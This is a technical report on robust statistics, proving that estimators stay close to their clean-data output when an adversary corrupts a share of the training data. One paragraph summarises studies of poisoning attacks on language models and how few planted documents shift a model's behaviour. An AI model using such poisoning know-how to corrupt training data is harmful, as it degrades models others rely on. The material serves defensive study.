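# Keeping a Learner's Output Close to Its Clean-Data Estimate When Training Data Are Corrupted

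## The guarantee and the example used throughout

Robust statistics deals with data that are partly wrong. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, calls it "the stability theory of statistical procedures". Statisticians take a procedure that works well when its assumptions hold, work out how far off it can be when they hold only roughly, and look for a better one if the error is too large. The field goes back to the 1960s, and for a long time it typically dealt with accidental errors, such as a mistyped number or a failing instrument. In machine learning, people also plant bad data on purpose. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give both problems as reasons for the recent work, citing biological datasets, where natural outliers are common, and data poisoning, where a small fraction of fake data degrades a trained model.

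In a narrower problem within this field, an adversary changes part of a training set, within stated limits, before a learner is run on it. The question is whether one can prove that the output will be close to what the original data would have given, whichever changes the adversary made.

### One bad point

A dataset is a list of $n$ points, each a number or a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is the dimension. An estimator is a rule that turns a dataset into an answer, such as the average. "Learner" is a broader term that also covers procedures as large as training a neural network. The clean data, $X$, are the dataset before the adversary changes it. The corrupted data, $Y$, are what the learner receives. The corruption share, $\eta$, is the largest fraction of points that the adversary may change.

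An adversary who can change one data point can move the average by any amount. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 have average 5 and median (middle value) 4. If the adversary can change one of them, $\eta$ is 20%. Replacing the 11 with 1,011 moves the average from 5 to 205. In general, replacing a point $x$ with $y$ moves the average of $n$ points by $(y-x)/n$, so to move the average by $\Delta$, the adversary needs only one new point at a distance of $n\Delta$ from the old one. A larger dataset only increases the distance required.

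The median is still 4 after that swap. The adversary can move it to 2 by replacing the 11 with a value below 2, or to 7 by replacing the 1 with a value above 7. Changing one point can move the median no further than a neighbouring value, and in a large sample from a bell curve the values near the middle lie very close together.

Hampel describes this contrast with the breakdown point, the largest fraction of arbitrary errors that a statistic tolerates before it becomes totally unreliable. The breakdown point is 0 for the average and 1/2 for the median. It is a good first check, but a coarse one. A statistic can be well short of breakdown and still have moved further than its user can accept, so the user also needs a bound on how far it can move.

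### The guarantee in symbols

The kind of statement to prove is this:

$$\Pr_{X}\Big[\,\text{for every } Y \in \mathcal{A}(X):\ \ \mathrm{dist}\big(\mathrm{robust}(Y),\ \mathrm{ideal}(X)\big) \le r\,\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\beta$$

In words, the guarantee is that with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the clean data $X$, every corrupted dataset $Y$ in the attack family gives a robust output within $r$ of the ideal output on $X$. This statement is easiest to explain from its innermost part outward.

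- $\mathrm{ideal}(X)$ is the clean estimate, the output of the ideal learner on the clean data. The ideal learner is whatever one would run if one knew the data to be clean and had unlimited computing time.
- $\mathrm{robust}(Y)$ is the output of the robust learner, the procedure one really runs, on the data one really has. It must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows like a fixed power of $n$ and $d$ and not exponentially.
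- $\mathrm{dist}$ is some way of measuring how far apart two outputs are, and $r$ is the closeness bound. One must be able to state $r$ without having seen $X$.
- $\mathcal{A}(X)$ is the attack family, the set of all datasets that the adversary may produce from $X$. A common choice is every dataset that differs from $X$ in at most $\eta n$ points.
- $\beta$ is the probability that the clean data themselves turn out so unlucky that the bound fails. "With high probability" is the usual shorthand for a small $\beta$.

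*Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) defines robust estimation in almost exactly this form. *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (Iverson, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound of the same form for a single procedure, whose output on $Y$ must be close to its own output on $X$.

For the average, the bound cannot hold for every $X$, so $\beta$ cannot be dropped. Compare a clean dataset of $n$ zeros with another made of $n-1$ zeros and one genuine value of $n\Delta$. Their averages are 0 and $\Delta$. The adversary can turn the second dataset into the first by changing a single point, so a learner that receives $n$ zeros cannot tell which of the two was the clean one. Its answer is at least $\Delta/2$ away from one of the averages, and $\Delta$ can be arbitrarily large. An assumption about where $X$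 comes from removes the problem by making datasets of the second kind extremely improbable. Chen and colleagues accordingly describe robustness as average-case in the clean data and worst-case in the corruptions. Making $\beta$ small also has little effect on the upper bound of Iverson and colleagues, where it enters only through a term $\log(1/\beta)$ added to the dimension. Going from one failure in a hundred to one in a million adds about 9 to a dimension of 100.

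The order of the two conditions in the formula above matters: Diakonikolas and Kane put the probability over the clean set first and the adversary's choice after it. Under a weaker guarantee, the bound would fail on at most one clean dataset in a thousand for any single attack planned in advance. But different attacks could break the bound on different datasets, and there are infinitely many attacks, so an adversary who looks at $X$ before choosing may find one that works nearly every time.

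Such an adversary is the standard assumption. In the lecture notes *Robust Statistics* (Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang, 2026), the adversary has unlimited computing power, has seen all the samples and knows which algorithm the learner will run. A defence that has survived ten known attacks may therefore fail against an eleventh designed by someone who has read its code. The word "every" in the guarantee covers such new attacks.

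### Why there are two learners

The robust learner and the ideal learner can be different procedures under the formula, and often they must be. One reason is that the ideal learner may be fragile. Chen and colleagues take as their targets the average and the least-squares fit (the line or plane with the smallest total squared error), or rescaled versions of these, because those are the best estimates on clean data of the kind they study. Corruption easily spoils both when they are computed on $Y$. But the adversary cannot change the average of $X$, and with $\eta$ at 1% the learner still has 99% of the data that determine it. Estimating it robustly is therefore not a contradiction, though Chen and colleagues remark that it sounds like one.

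The other reason is computing time. Diakonikolas and Kane describe an estimator for the centre of a Gaussian cloud whose error is as small as the corruption allows, up to a constant factor. It takes a one-dimensional median along each of many directions and then combines the results. The number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension, and even $2^d$ directions in $d$ dimensions would mean about $10^{30}$ when $d = 100$. Somebody could reasonably choose this procedure as the ideal learner, but it would be impossible to run in that many dimensions.

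### 10,000 points in 100 dimensions

A single example can illustrate most of the theory. The clean data $X$ are $n = 10{,}000$ points in $d = 100$ dimensions, drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve, extended to many dimensions) with identity covariance. This means that the 100 coordinates vary independently, each with standard deviation 1 around its own mean. The task is to estimate the unknown vector of means, $\mu$, and the ideal learner is the plain average. The adversary sees all of $X$ and may replace any 100 points, or 1% of the data, with anything. Distance is measured by the Euclidean norm $\|v\|$, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of $v$.

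Even without an adversary, the average differs slightly from $\mu$. Each coordinate of the average has variance $1/n$, so the squared distance to $\mu$ is $d/n = 0.01$ on average and the distance is about $\sqrt{d/n} = 0.1$. Diakonikolas and Kane note that no estimator improves on this rate. This distance of 0.1 is the baseline for judging the adversary's effect.

In the crude attack, the same one used on the five numbers, a single point at distance 10,000 moves the average by 1, which is ten times the ordinary sampling error. The obvious defence is to discard any point that lies too far from the rest. The squared distance of a clean point from $\mu$ is a sum of 100 terms that average 1 each, so a typical clean point lies at distance $\sqrt{100} = 10$, and nearly all 10,000 of them lie between 7 and 13. A cut-off at 13 would therefore discard almost no clean points, while a cut-off at 10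 would discard about half.

The adversary therefore keeps the bad points under the cut-off. Suppose $\mu = 0$ and all 100 bad points are the same vector, $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$. Its length is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, which is typical of a clean point. Each of its coordinates is one standard deviation above the mean, and about one clean coordinate in six is higher than that, so checking coordinates one at a time doesn't expose the bad points either. But they make up 1% of the data and all shift the average in the same direction, raising every coordinate by about 0.01. A vector with 100 coordinates of 0.01 has length 0.1, so the attack moves the estimate by as much as the sampling error, even though every bad point passes the length check. Hopkins and colleagues use the same construction to show why naive outlier removal fails in high dimensions.

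An adversary who also picks the victims well gets a little more. If the 100 deleted points are the clean ones that lie furthest in the opposite direction, their loss adds roughly another 0.03, for a total near 0.13. (Identical copies would of course look suspicious to anyone searching for duplicates, but a little random jitter hides them at almost no cost to the attack.)

The shift from the bad points is $\eta\sqrt{d}$, which does not depend on $n$. With a million points instead of 10,000, and still 1% of them bad, the sampling error falls to 0.01 while the shift stays at 0.1. More data therefore makes the shift larger relative to the sampling error, and the shift itself grows with the dimension $d$.

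The median, which worked for five numbers, also fails to solve the problem here. Taking the median of each coordinate separately keeps every coordinate within about 0.013 of where it was, but 100 errors of that size, all with the same sign, again add up to a distance of about 0.13. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that this estimator can have an error of order $\eta\sqrt{d}$, just like the average after a length check.

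The attack works only if the bad points lie in a similar direction, which Diakonikolas and Kane call a "conspiracy" of outliers. If the bad points have length 10 but point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the average moves by only about 0.01. When they share a direction, the variance of the data along it nearly doubles in this example, and efficient outlier removal works by looking for directions with unusually high variance.

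The plain average therefore has no finite $r$. If we average after a length check, $r$ is at least about 0.1 and grows with the dimension. This report uses the example to examine whether some other learner can achieve an $r$ well below 0.1 in reasonable time.

### Who wants such a bound, and what they have to decide

Statisticians with faulty records want such a guarantee, and for them a corrupted share of 1% is not pessimistic. Hampel puts gross errors in routine scientific data at typically 1 to 10%. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled published error rates and found 6.57% of fields wrong where staff had copied data out of medical records, against 0.29% for single data entry. These rates are per field, whereas $\eta$ is the share of whole points that are corrupted. If errors fell independently at 0.29% on records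 of 100 fields, about a quarter of the records would contain at least one. Model builders who train on text from strangers face much smaller corrupted shares, but the corruption can be deliberate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of malicious documents an attack needs hardly changes as the training set grows from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (word fragments), so the necessary share falls about fortyfold. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), planted public comments that made up 0.001% of the training tokens raised a small model's preference for the attacker's favoured answer from 55.3% to 58.3%, and comments that made up 0.1% raised it to 73.9%. A bound that is informative only at $\eta = 1\%$ may be of little use against such attacks.

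Anyone who sets out to obtain such a proof, or to judge somebody else's, has a series of things to settle:

- what the output should stay close to: the clean estimate, the true $\mu$, or the robust learner's own output on clean data;
- which distance to use, given what the output is for;
- which attacks the bound must cover, and up to what $\eta$;
- whether any learner at all, however slow, can achieve the hoped-for $r$;
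- whether a fast learner can, either one built for the purpose or one borrowed from differential privacy (a limit on how much changing one record can alter the distribution of an algorithm's output), and whether the method extends from averages to trained models;
- whether a bound stated in advance is necessary, or a certificate computed for the particular data in hand will do;
- whether the premises, such as the Gaussian shape and the 1%, survive contact with real attacks.

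## What the output should stay close to

One can compare a robust learner's output on the corrupted data, $\mathrm{robust}(Y)$, with three things: the true quantity that the data are evidence about, the same learner's output on the clean data, or a different, ideal learner's output on the clean data. For the 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, these are the mean vector $\mu$, $\mathrm{robust}(X)$ and the plain average of $X$. Each comparison gives a different distance to bound, and what matters each time is the largest value that any attack in the family can produce:

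- the error, $a$, is the distance from $\mathrm{robust}(Y)$ to $\mu$;
- the shift, $b$, is the distance from $\mathrm{robust}(Y)$ to $\mathrm{robust}(X)$;
- the distance to the clean estimate, $c$, runs from $\mathrm{robust}(Y)$ to $\mathrm{ideal}(X)$.

Most work in robust statistics bounds the error. The guarantee written out in symbols above is a bound on $c$.

### Which bound implies which

The triangle inequality connects the three: going from one point to another directly is never longer than going by way of a third. A bound on $c$ therefore gives

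$$a \le c + \|\mathrm{ideal}(X)-\mu\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad b \le 2c.$$

The first of these follows from the triangle inequality, using the clean estimate as the point between $\mathrm{robust}(Y)$ and $\mu$. The second holds because the adversary may change nothing, so the attack family includes the clean dataset. $\mathrm{robust}(X)$ and $\mathrm{robust}(Y)$ are therefore both within $c$ of the clean estimate, and at most $2c$ apart.

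A bound on the shift gives

$$a \le b + \|\mathrm{robust}(X)-\mu\| \qquad\text{and}\qquad c \le b + \|\mathrm{robust}(X)-\mathrm{ideal}(X)\|.$$

Both also require knowing how well the robust learner does on clean data, because a small shift alone doesn't show that a learner is accurate. For example, a learner that ignores its data and always answers zero has $b = 0$. Iverson and colleagues therefore ask for accuracy on clean data as well as a small shift, and point out that the two together bound the error.

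A bound on the error also gives a bound on the distance from the clean-data estimate, but a loose one, because $a$ already includes the sampling error and the conversion adds it again. Suppose both learners come within 0.1 of $\mu$ on clean data, which is the ordinary sampling error in the running example. The table shows what follows from each kind of proof.

| What the proof shows | Error $a$ at most | Shift $b$ at most | Distance to clean estimate $c$ at most |
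|---|---|---|---|
| $c \le 0.05$ | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| $b \le 0.05$ | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| $a \le 0.15$ | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three proofs give the same bound on the error, but only the bound on $c$ keeps everything else small. The value in the middle row is 0.25 because $\mathrm{robust}(X)$ and the plain average could lie on opposite sides of $\mu$. It drops to 0.05 if the robust learner returns the plain average whenever its data are clean. Iverson and colleagues achieve this, with high probability, for a slow procedure that searches for plausible repairs of the dataset. Their version picks the repair that alters the fewest points, so it alters none when the data are clean.

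### Bias and breakdown

Statisticians have studied the shift for decades, mostly by way of the breakdown point. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, credit the original idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, and the simpler version for finite samples to Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983. The finite-sample version has two steps, which Loh sets out in course notes from 2025. The bias of an estimator $T$ at a dataset $X$, when an adversary may change $m$ points, is

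$$b(m; X, T) = \sup_{X'} |T(X') - T(X)|,$$

where $X'$ runs over all datasets that differ from $X$ in at most $m$ points, and "sup" means the largest value or the limit that the values approach. ("Bias" here has nothing to do with an estimator being wrong on average.) The breakdown point is the largest share of changed points at which this is still finite:

$$\varepsilon^*(X,T) = \frac{1}{n}\max\{m : b(m;X,T) < \infty\}.$$

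For the same numbers 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, changing one point can move the median from 4 to 7, so its bias is 3. Changing two can move it to 11, which makes the bias 7, and changing three makes the bias infinite. The median's breakdown point is therefore 2/5. The average has infinite bias as soon as $m = 1$, so its breakdown point is 0. Some definitions, including the one in *Breakdown and Groups*, instead count the smallest share that causes breakdown, which gives 3/5 for the median and 1/5 for the average. For 10,000 points the two conventions differ by 0.0001.

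The bias depends on the fraction of data that is corrupted, and the breakdown point is only the fraction at which the bias becomes infinite. Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, studied estimators that choose $T$ to minimize the total penalty $\sum \rho(x_i - T)$. If the penalty is symmetric and its slope is bounded and never decreases, the breakdown point is always 1/2. This class includes the median, whose penalty is the absolute value, and many estimators that behave quite differently from it on ordinary data. Even when the penalty levels off, so that very distant points stop mattering, the breakdown point is typically only slightly below 1/2.

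Loh adds that the breakdown point does not involve a distribution. The size of the bias, however, depends heavily on the data. In a dataset of 5,001 zeros and 5,000 copies of 1,000, the median is 0, and an adversary who replaces one zero with 1,000 moves it to 1,000. With 10,001 draws from a bell curve of standard deviation 1, the same change has almost no effect. The median's breakdown point is practically 1/2 in both cases.

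### Empirical sensitivity

A useful measure of the shift therefore has to take into account which clean datasets are likely. Iverson and colleagues build one in two stages. The pointwise empirical sensitivity of an estimator $f$ at a particular dataset $X$ is

$$S_\eta^f(X) = \sup_{X'} \|f(X) - f(X')\|,$$

where $X'$ may differ from $X$ in at most $\eta n$ points, rounded down. This is the finite-sample bias with $m = \eta n$, extended to outputs with many coordinates. Privacy researchers already knew it as local sensitivity. The new stage is to average over clean datasets from a source with parameter $\theta$:

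$$\mathsf{ES}_{\eta,q}(f;\theta) = \Big(\mathbb{E}_{X}\big[S_\eta^f(X)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad q = 1 \text{ or } 2.$$

With $q = 1$ this is the average of the pointwise values, and with $q = 2$ it is their root mean square, which gives more weight to datasets where the shift is large. The adversary chooses the worst $X'$ separately for each $X$, inside the expectation. Instead of averaging, one can require the pointwise value to stay below some $b$ with probability $1-\beta$, a condition with the same form as the guarantee.

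Iverson and colleagues use the median to show how much an error bound can miss. Take one coordinate of the running example, so 10,000 numbers with standard deviation 1. The bell curve has height 0.4 at its centre, so about 4,000 of the numbers would fit into an interval of length 1 at that density, and neighbours near the middle lie about $1/4{,}000 = 0.00025$ apart. Changing one point moves the median by roughly one such spacing. (An adversary who checks which side has the wider spacing gets slightly more.)

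The median's own sampling error is much larger, about $1.25/\sqrt{n} = 0.0125$. An error bound must include this error with or without an attack, so it shows only that $\mathrm{median}(X)$ and $\mathrm{median}(Y)$ are both within about 0.0125 of $\mu$. The shift between them could then be around 0.01, or up to 0.025 if they were on opposite sides of $\mu$. The real shift is fifty to a hundred times smaller because the two medians share nearly all of their sampling error. For example, if the clean median is 0.0125 above $\mu$, the corrupted one is also about 0.0125 above it.

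The proof for $k$ changed points is a counting argument. Let $n$ be odd, let the median be the $m$-th smallest value, and consider the clean value $k$ places above it. At least $m+k$ clean values are at or below that value. The adversary can change at most $k of them, so at least $m$ remain, which is a majority, and the new median cannot be higher than that value. The same argument bounds the new median from below. The proof must then show that values near the middle of a Gaussian sample lie close together. Iverson and colleagues find that for $\eta$ below one third the shift is at most a constant times $\eta + \log(1/\beta)/n$, except with probability $\beta$ plus a term that shrinks exponentially in $n$.

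By changing 100 points, the 1% of the running example, the adversary can move the median by 100 spacings, or 0.025. (The earlier attack on the coordinate medians moved each by only half as much, because about half of the points it replaced were already above the median.) A shift of 0.025 is twice the sampling error, so in one dimension the error and the shift are of similar size. The distinction between them matters much only when the adversary changes far fewer than about 50 of the 10,000 points.

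### The price of a small shift on every dataset

Empirical sensitivity allows for unlucky clean data. A stricter requirement would cover every possible dataset, including the one with 5,001 zeros. In *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026) call a learner worst-case stable at level $\tau$ if changing one point of any dataset moves its output by at most $\tau$, averaged over the learner's random choices. They work out how accurate such a learner can be.

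Their basic lower bound takes only a few lines. Take two data sources whose means are $\Delta$ apart, and pair datasets from one with datasets from the other so that the partners differ in $K$ points on average. One can turn a dataset into its partner by changing those points one at a time, so the outputs on the two differ by at most $K\tau$ on average. But if the learner's average error is at most $e$ on both sources, its outputs must differ by at least $\Delta - 2e$. Hence

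$$e \ \ge\ \frac{\Delta - K\tau}{2}.$$

If $\mu$ can be anywhere, the error has no upper limit, because $K$ is at most $n$ and for any finite $\tau$ there are sources with $\Delta$ far larger than $n\tau$. In the running example, no learner with a finite worst-case stability level therefore has a bounded error. Yet the median of each coordinate is reasonably accurate wherever $\mu$ lies, and changing one point typically moves it very little. These facts are compatible because an accurate learner's output must jump somewhere between a dataset centred at 0 and one centred at 1,000. The median jumps when the data are split evenly between the two centres, and a Gaussian source almost never produces such a dataset.

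If all the points lie within a known distance $R$ of the origin, worst-case stability becomes possible, and some of it can be had without increasing the error. Replacing one point moves the plain average by at most $2R/n$, and the average has the best possible squared error for such data, of order $R^2/n$. But Chakraborty and colleagues show that a learner twenty times as stable, with $\tau = R/(10n)$, has a squared error of order $R^2$, as it would if it ignored the data.

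For data with heavy tails, the error rises gradually as $\tau$ shrinks. Suppose that the average squared length of a point is known to be at most $R^2$, but single points can be arbitrarily long. The best squared error is again of order $R^2/n$, but reaching it requires a $\tau$ of order $R/\sqrt{n}$, which lets a single point move the answer about as far as the whole sampling error. With 10,000 points and constant factors left out, requiring $\tau = 10R/n$ raises the squared error from $R^2/10{,}000$ to $R^2/100$. The error rises because the optimal learner replaces every point longer than $n\tau/2$ with zero before averaging, so a smaller $\tau$ discards more genuine data. Similarly, when estimating the height of a smooth curve at one place from noisy measurements, the best accuracy for curves with bounded slope requires a $\tau$ of order $n^{-2/3}$, which is about twenty times $1/n$ when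 $n = 10{,}000$.

Chakraborty and colleagues also study a milder condition that still covers every dataset but averages over which point changes. Under this condition, a level of order $R/n$ is enough for full accuracy with heavy-tailed data. This is reassuring for accidental errors, but an adversary chooses which point to change, so the worst-case figures apply to attacks. Those figures are for one changed point, and the adversary can change $\eta n$.

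### The clean estimate as the target

A mediocre learner can also have a small shift. On 10,000 clean Gaussian numbers, the median has a sampling error of 0.0125, compared with 0.01 for the average, and the two typically lie 0.0076 apart. If an adversary changes a single point, the median shifts by about 0.00025, but its distance to the clean average stays at about 0.0076 and its error at about 0.0125. Because that distance remains even without corruption, a bound on $c$ that goes to zero with $\eta$ requires a learner other than the median.

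The definition that Chen and colleagues give for this target applies to any statistic. Let $f$ be a function that turns a dataset into a list of numbers. Draw the points of $X$ independently from a distribution with parameter $\theta$, and let an adversary who sees them all replace a share $\eta < 1/2$ of them with arbitrary points, giving $Y$. A learner $M$ robustly estimates $f$ to error $\alpha$ with probability $1-\beta$ if

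$$\Pr\big[\,\|M(Y) - f(X)\| \le \alpha\,\big] \ge 1-\beta.$$

The definition doesn't say "for every $Y$", but an adversary who knows the data and the learner can still find the worst $Y$ if the learner makes no random choices. The definition bounds the shift when $f = M$, and it would bound the error if $f$ ignored the data and returned the true $\theta$. Chen and colleagues choose the average and closely related functions for $f$.

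The average is fragile only as a procedure that one runs on $Y$, and a small thought experiment shows how much of the clean average an attack can hide. Imagine that somebody told the learner which 100 of the 10,000 points were bad. The clean average is

$$\bar X = 0.99 \times (\text{average of the 9,900 survivors}) + 0.01 \times (\text{average of the 100 lost points}),$$

and only the last average is unknown. For 100 points lost at random it lies about $\sqrt{100/100} = 1$ from $\mu$, which after multiplication by 0.01 makes a difference of 0.01. An adversary who chooses the victims can push the lost average to a distance of 3 or 4, but hardly further, because a Gaussian sample of this size contains no more extreme group of 100. The average of the survivors therefore misses the clean average by at most about 0.04, well below the sampling error of 0.1. Nobody tells a real learner which points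 are bad, of course, and that is where the difficulty lies. The argument also relies on the Gaussian source, which limits how extreme the lost points can be.

### Splitting the squared error

Why go to this trouble, when the clean average is only a stand-in for $\mu$? Chen and colleagues have a precise answer for Bayesian estimation, where $\mu$ is itself random, with a known distribution called the prior. The best estimate from clean data is then the posterior mean $p(X)$, the average of $\mu$ over all its possible values, weighted by how probable each one is given $X$. With a Gaussian prior centred at zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate, it is just a shrunken average:

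$$p(X) = \frac{n}{n + 1/\sigma^2}\,\bar X.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $\sigma = 1$, the factor is 0.9999. For the same $n$ and a very confident prior with $\sigma = 0.01$, it is 1/2. The adversary can't change $n$ or $\sigma$, so anyone who can recover $\bar X$ can also recover $p(X)$.

Now take any estimate $\hat\mu$ and write its error as $(\hat\mu - p) + (p - \mu)$. Squaring gives

$$\|\hat\mu - \mu\|^2 = \|\hat\mu - p\|^2 + \|p-\mu\|^2 + 2\langle \hat\mu - p,\ p - \mu\rangle.$$

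Hold $X$ fixed and average over $\mu$. Both $\hat\mu$ and $p$ depend only on $X$, so $\hat\mu - p$ stays the same, while $p - \mu$ averages to zero, because $p$ is by definition the average of $\mu$ given $X$. The last term vanishes, and averaging over $X$ as well leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\mu - \mu\|^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\|p - \mu\|^2}_{\text{Bayes-optimal error}} + \ \mathbb{E}\|\hat\mu - p\|^2.$$

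No learner can reduce the Bayes-optimal error, even with clean data and unlimited time, so a better learner can improve only the other term, the squared distance to the posterior mean.

Chen and colleagues state this for an estimate computed from $X$. It also holds for $\mathrm{robust}(Y)$ if the adversary knows nothing about $\mu$ beyond what $X$ reveals, because $Y$ then contains no further information about $\mu$. With an unavoidable error of 0.1 and a distance of 0.05 to the posterior mean, the total error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.112$. An adversary who has learned $\mu$ from another source can always push the estimate away from $\mu$, which makes the cross term positive. In that case we can only use the triangle inequality, which bounds the total error by 0.15.

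### Which target to choose

The error is the right quantity to bound when the sample matters only as evidence about the world, as when a hospital measures 10,000 patients to learn about a whole population. It is also the right quantity to bound when the goal is to predict new data. Chen and colleagues note that the expected squared distance from an estimate to a new data point is the squared error plus the variance of the point, and no estimate can change that variance.

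A bound on how far an attacker could shift a learner's output is useful to someone who already relies on that learner. It doesn't require a true parameter or an agreed ideal learner, and a large neural network may have neither. The bound doesn't show that the learner gives good answers on clean data, which requires separate evidence.

The clean estimate is the obvious target when the question is about the dataset itself. If the 10,000 points are the salaries of a firm's 10,000 employees and the question is what the firm pays on average, the clean average is the answer. The clean estimate is also a convenient target when statisticians have already analysed the ideal learner, because their results apply to the robust output after a correction of $c$. In the running example, $\mu$ lies within 0.112 of the clean average with probability 95%. If $c = 0.05$, $\mu$ lies within 0.162 of the robust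 output with probability at least 95% minus $\beta$.

A bound on $c$ isolates the effect of the attack, whereas a bound on the error in estimating $\mu$ also includes sampling error. The clean estimate is itself about 0.1 away from $\mu$ because it uses only 10,000 points, and it would be that far away even without an adversary. Someone who wants $\mu$ can therefore object that reducing $c$ from 0.05 to 0.01 lowers the bound on the error only from 0.15 to 0.11. But a reader who sees only the bound of 0.15 cannot tell whether the attack accounts for a third of it or almost none.

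Proofs in this field also tend to ignore constant factors. If a proof shows only that the error is at most three times $0.1 + 0.01$, the factor of three affects the bound far more than the attack does. Chen and colleagues remark that when an analysis targets a property of the data, it can no longer absorb such slack into the sampling error. They need that precision for private estimation, where they want the excess over the Bayes-optimal error to be small.

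Staying close to the ideal learner's clean estimate doesn't help if the ideal learner is a bad choice. When data have very heavy tails, a few genuine but extreme points can pull the plain average far from $\mu$. A robust learner that discarded those points would estimate $\mu$ better, even though its output would be further from the clean estimate.

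## Choosing the distance

The guarantee bounds $\mathrm{dist}(\mathrm{robust}(Y), \mathrm{ideal}(X))$ by $r$, so $r$ has no meaning until we specify $\mathrm{dist}$. The running example uses the Euclidean norm, which suits a vector of means. For a covariance matrix, a classifier or a learner that makes random choices, the same attack can look negligible under one distance and as damaging as possible under another. A proof for one distance carries over to another only under conditions that need checking. Below, $u$ is the robust output on $Y$ and $v$ is the clean estimate.

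### Distances between parameters

If the Euclidean distance $\|u-v\|$ is at most $r$, every parameter is within $r$ of its clean value, and so is every weighted sum of parameters whose squared weights add up to 1. This is useful when nobody knows yet how the parameters will be combined. For example, an attack that raises each of 100 parameters by only 0.01 moves their sum divided by 10 by 0.1, which is also the Euclidean distance between the two parameter vectors.

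The Euclidean distance depends on units. Switching a length coordinate from metres to millimetres multiplies the difference in that coordinate by a thousand. For neural networks, the distance between two sets of weights can also be large when both give exactly the same function, as when two hidden units are swapped along with all their connections.

The Mahalanobis distance removes the dependence on units by rescaling with the data's covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

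$$\|u-v\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{(u-v)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(u-v)}.$$

When the coordinates are uncorrelated, this divides each difference by the standard deviation of its coordinate before squaring and adding. In general it is the shift counted in standard deviations, along the direction where that count is highest. In the running example $\Sigma$ is the identity, so the two distances agree. Otherwise, if $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the standard deviations of the data in the directions of least and most variance,

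$$\sigma_{\min}\,\|u-v\|_\Sigma \ \le\ \|u-v\| \ \le\ \sigma_{\max}\,\|u-v\|_\Sigma.$$

A Mahalanobis bound therefore gives a Euclidean one if the largest variance is known. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) proves a Mahalanobis bound for the mean of data with unknown covariance and deduces the Euclidean bound from it (SoS is short for sum-of-squares, a family of convex programs). Converting a Euclidean bound to a Mahalanobis one requires a lower limit on the smallest variance, and the conversion can fail badly without it.

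### A covariance estimate that is close and useless

Suppose that a weather station records the temperature and the difference between its two thermometers. The temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree, the difference has one of 0.01 degrees, and the two are uncorrelated. The true covariance matrix and a poor estimate of it might be

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.0001 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}.$$

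The Euclidean distance between two matrices is the Frobenius norm of their difference, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The distance between the estimate and $\Sigma$ is 0.0099, about 1% of the norm of $\Sigma$. But the estimate puts the standard deviation of the difference between the thermometer readings at 0.1 degrees, ten times too high. A station that used the estimate to spot broken thermometers would treat a gap of 0.1 degrees as routine, although a gap of ten true standard deviations almost never occurs by chance.

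The remedy is again to rescale. Novikov (2025), in *Nearly Optimal Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation Beyond Gaussians*, measures the relative Frobenius error,

$$\rho = \|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\hat\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} - I\|_F,$$

which is 99 for the thermometers. A relative error of $\rho$ implies an ordinary Frobenius error of at most $\rho$ times the largest variance in any direction. For the reverse conversion one divides by the smallest variance, and $0.0099/0.0001$ gives the 99. Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, bound the ordinary Frobenius error, but they assume that the variance in every direction lies between two fixed positive constants. Under that assumption the two kinds of error differ by at most a constant factor. Someone with two nearly redundant thermometers should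 check how small the lower constant has to be before relying on such a bound.

Novikov also uses the relative spectral norm, which measures only the largest error in any single direction. An estimate that is 1% too large in all 100 directions has a relative spectral error of 0.01 and a relative Frobenius error of 0.1. In $d$ dimensions, the Frobenius error can be up to $\sqrt{d}$ times the spectral error. The spectral norm is enough for looking at one direction at a time, but the Frobenius norm matters when using the whole fitted distribution.

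### Total variation between fitted distributions

Often the parameters are only a means of describing a distribution, and one can then compare the distributions directly. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, describe total variation distance in two equivalent ways. It is half the area between the two distributions' density curves. It is also the smallest possible probability that two points differ when they are drawn jointly, one from each distribution. If the total variation distance between the fitted distribution and the clean-data estimate is 0.04, their probabilities for any event, such as a flood, differ by at most four percentage points.

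For two Gaussians with identity covariance and means $\Delta$ apart, there is an exact formula. The event on which they differ most is the half of space nearer to one of the means. Its probabilities are $\Phi(\Delta/2)$ and $1-\Phi(\Delta/2)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below $t$. Hence

$$\mathrm{TV} = 2\Phi(\Delta/2) - 1 \ \approx\ 0.4\,\Delta \quad \text{for small } \Delta.$$

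A shift of 0.1, as in the attack that passes the length check, gives a total variation of 0.04. A shift of 1 gives 0.38, and a shift of 3 gives 0.87. If the two Gaussians share some other covariance, the formula still holds with $\Delta$ as the Mahalanobis distance.

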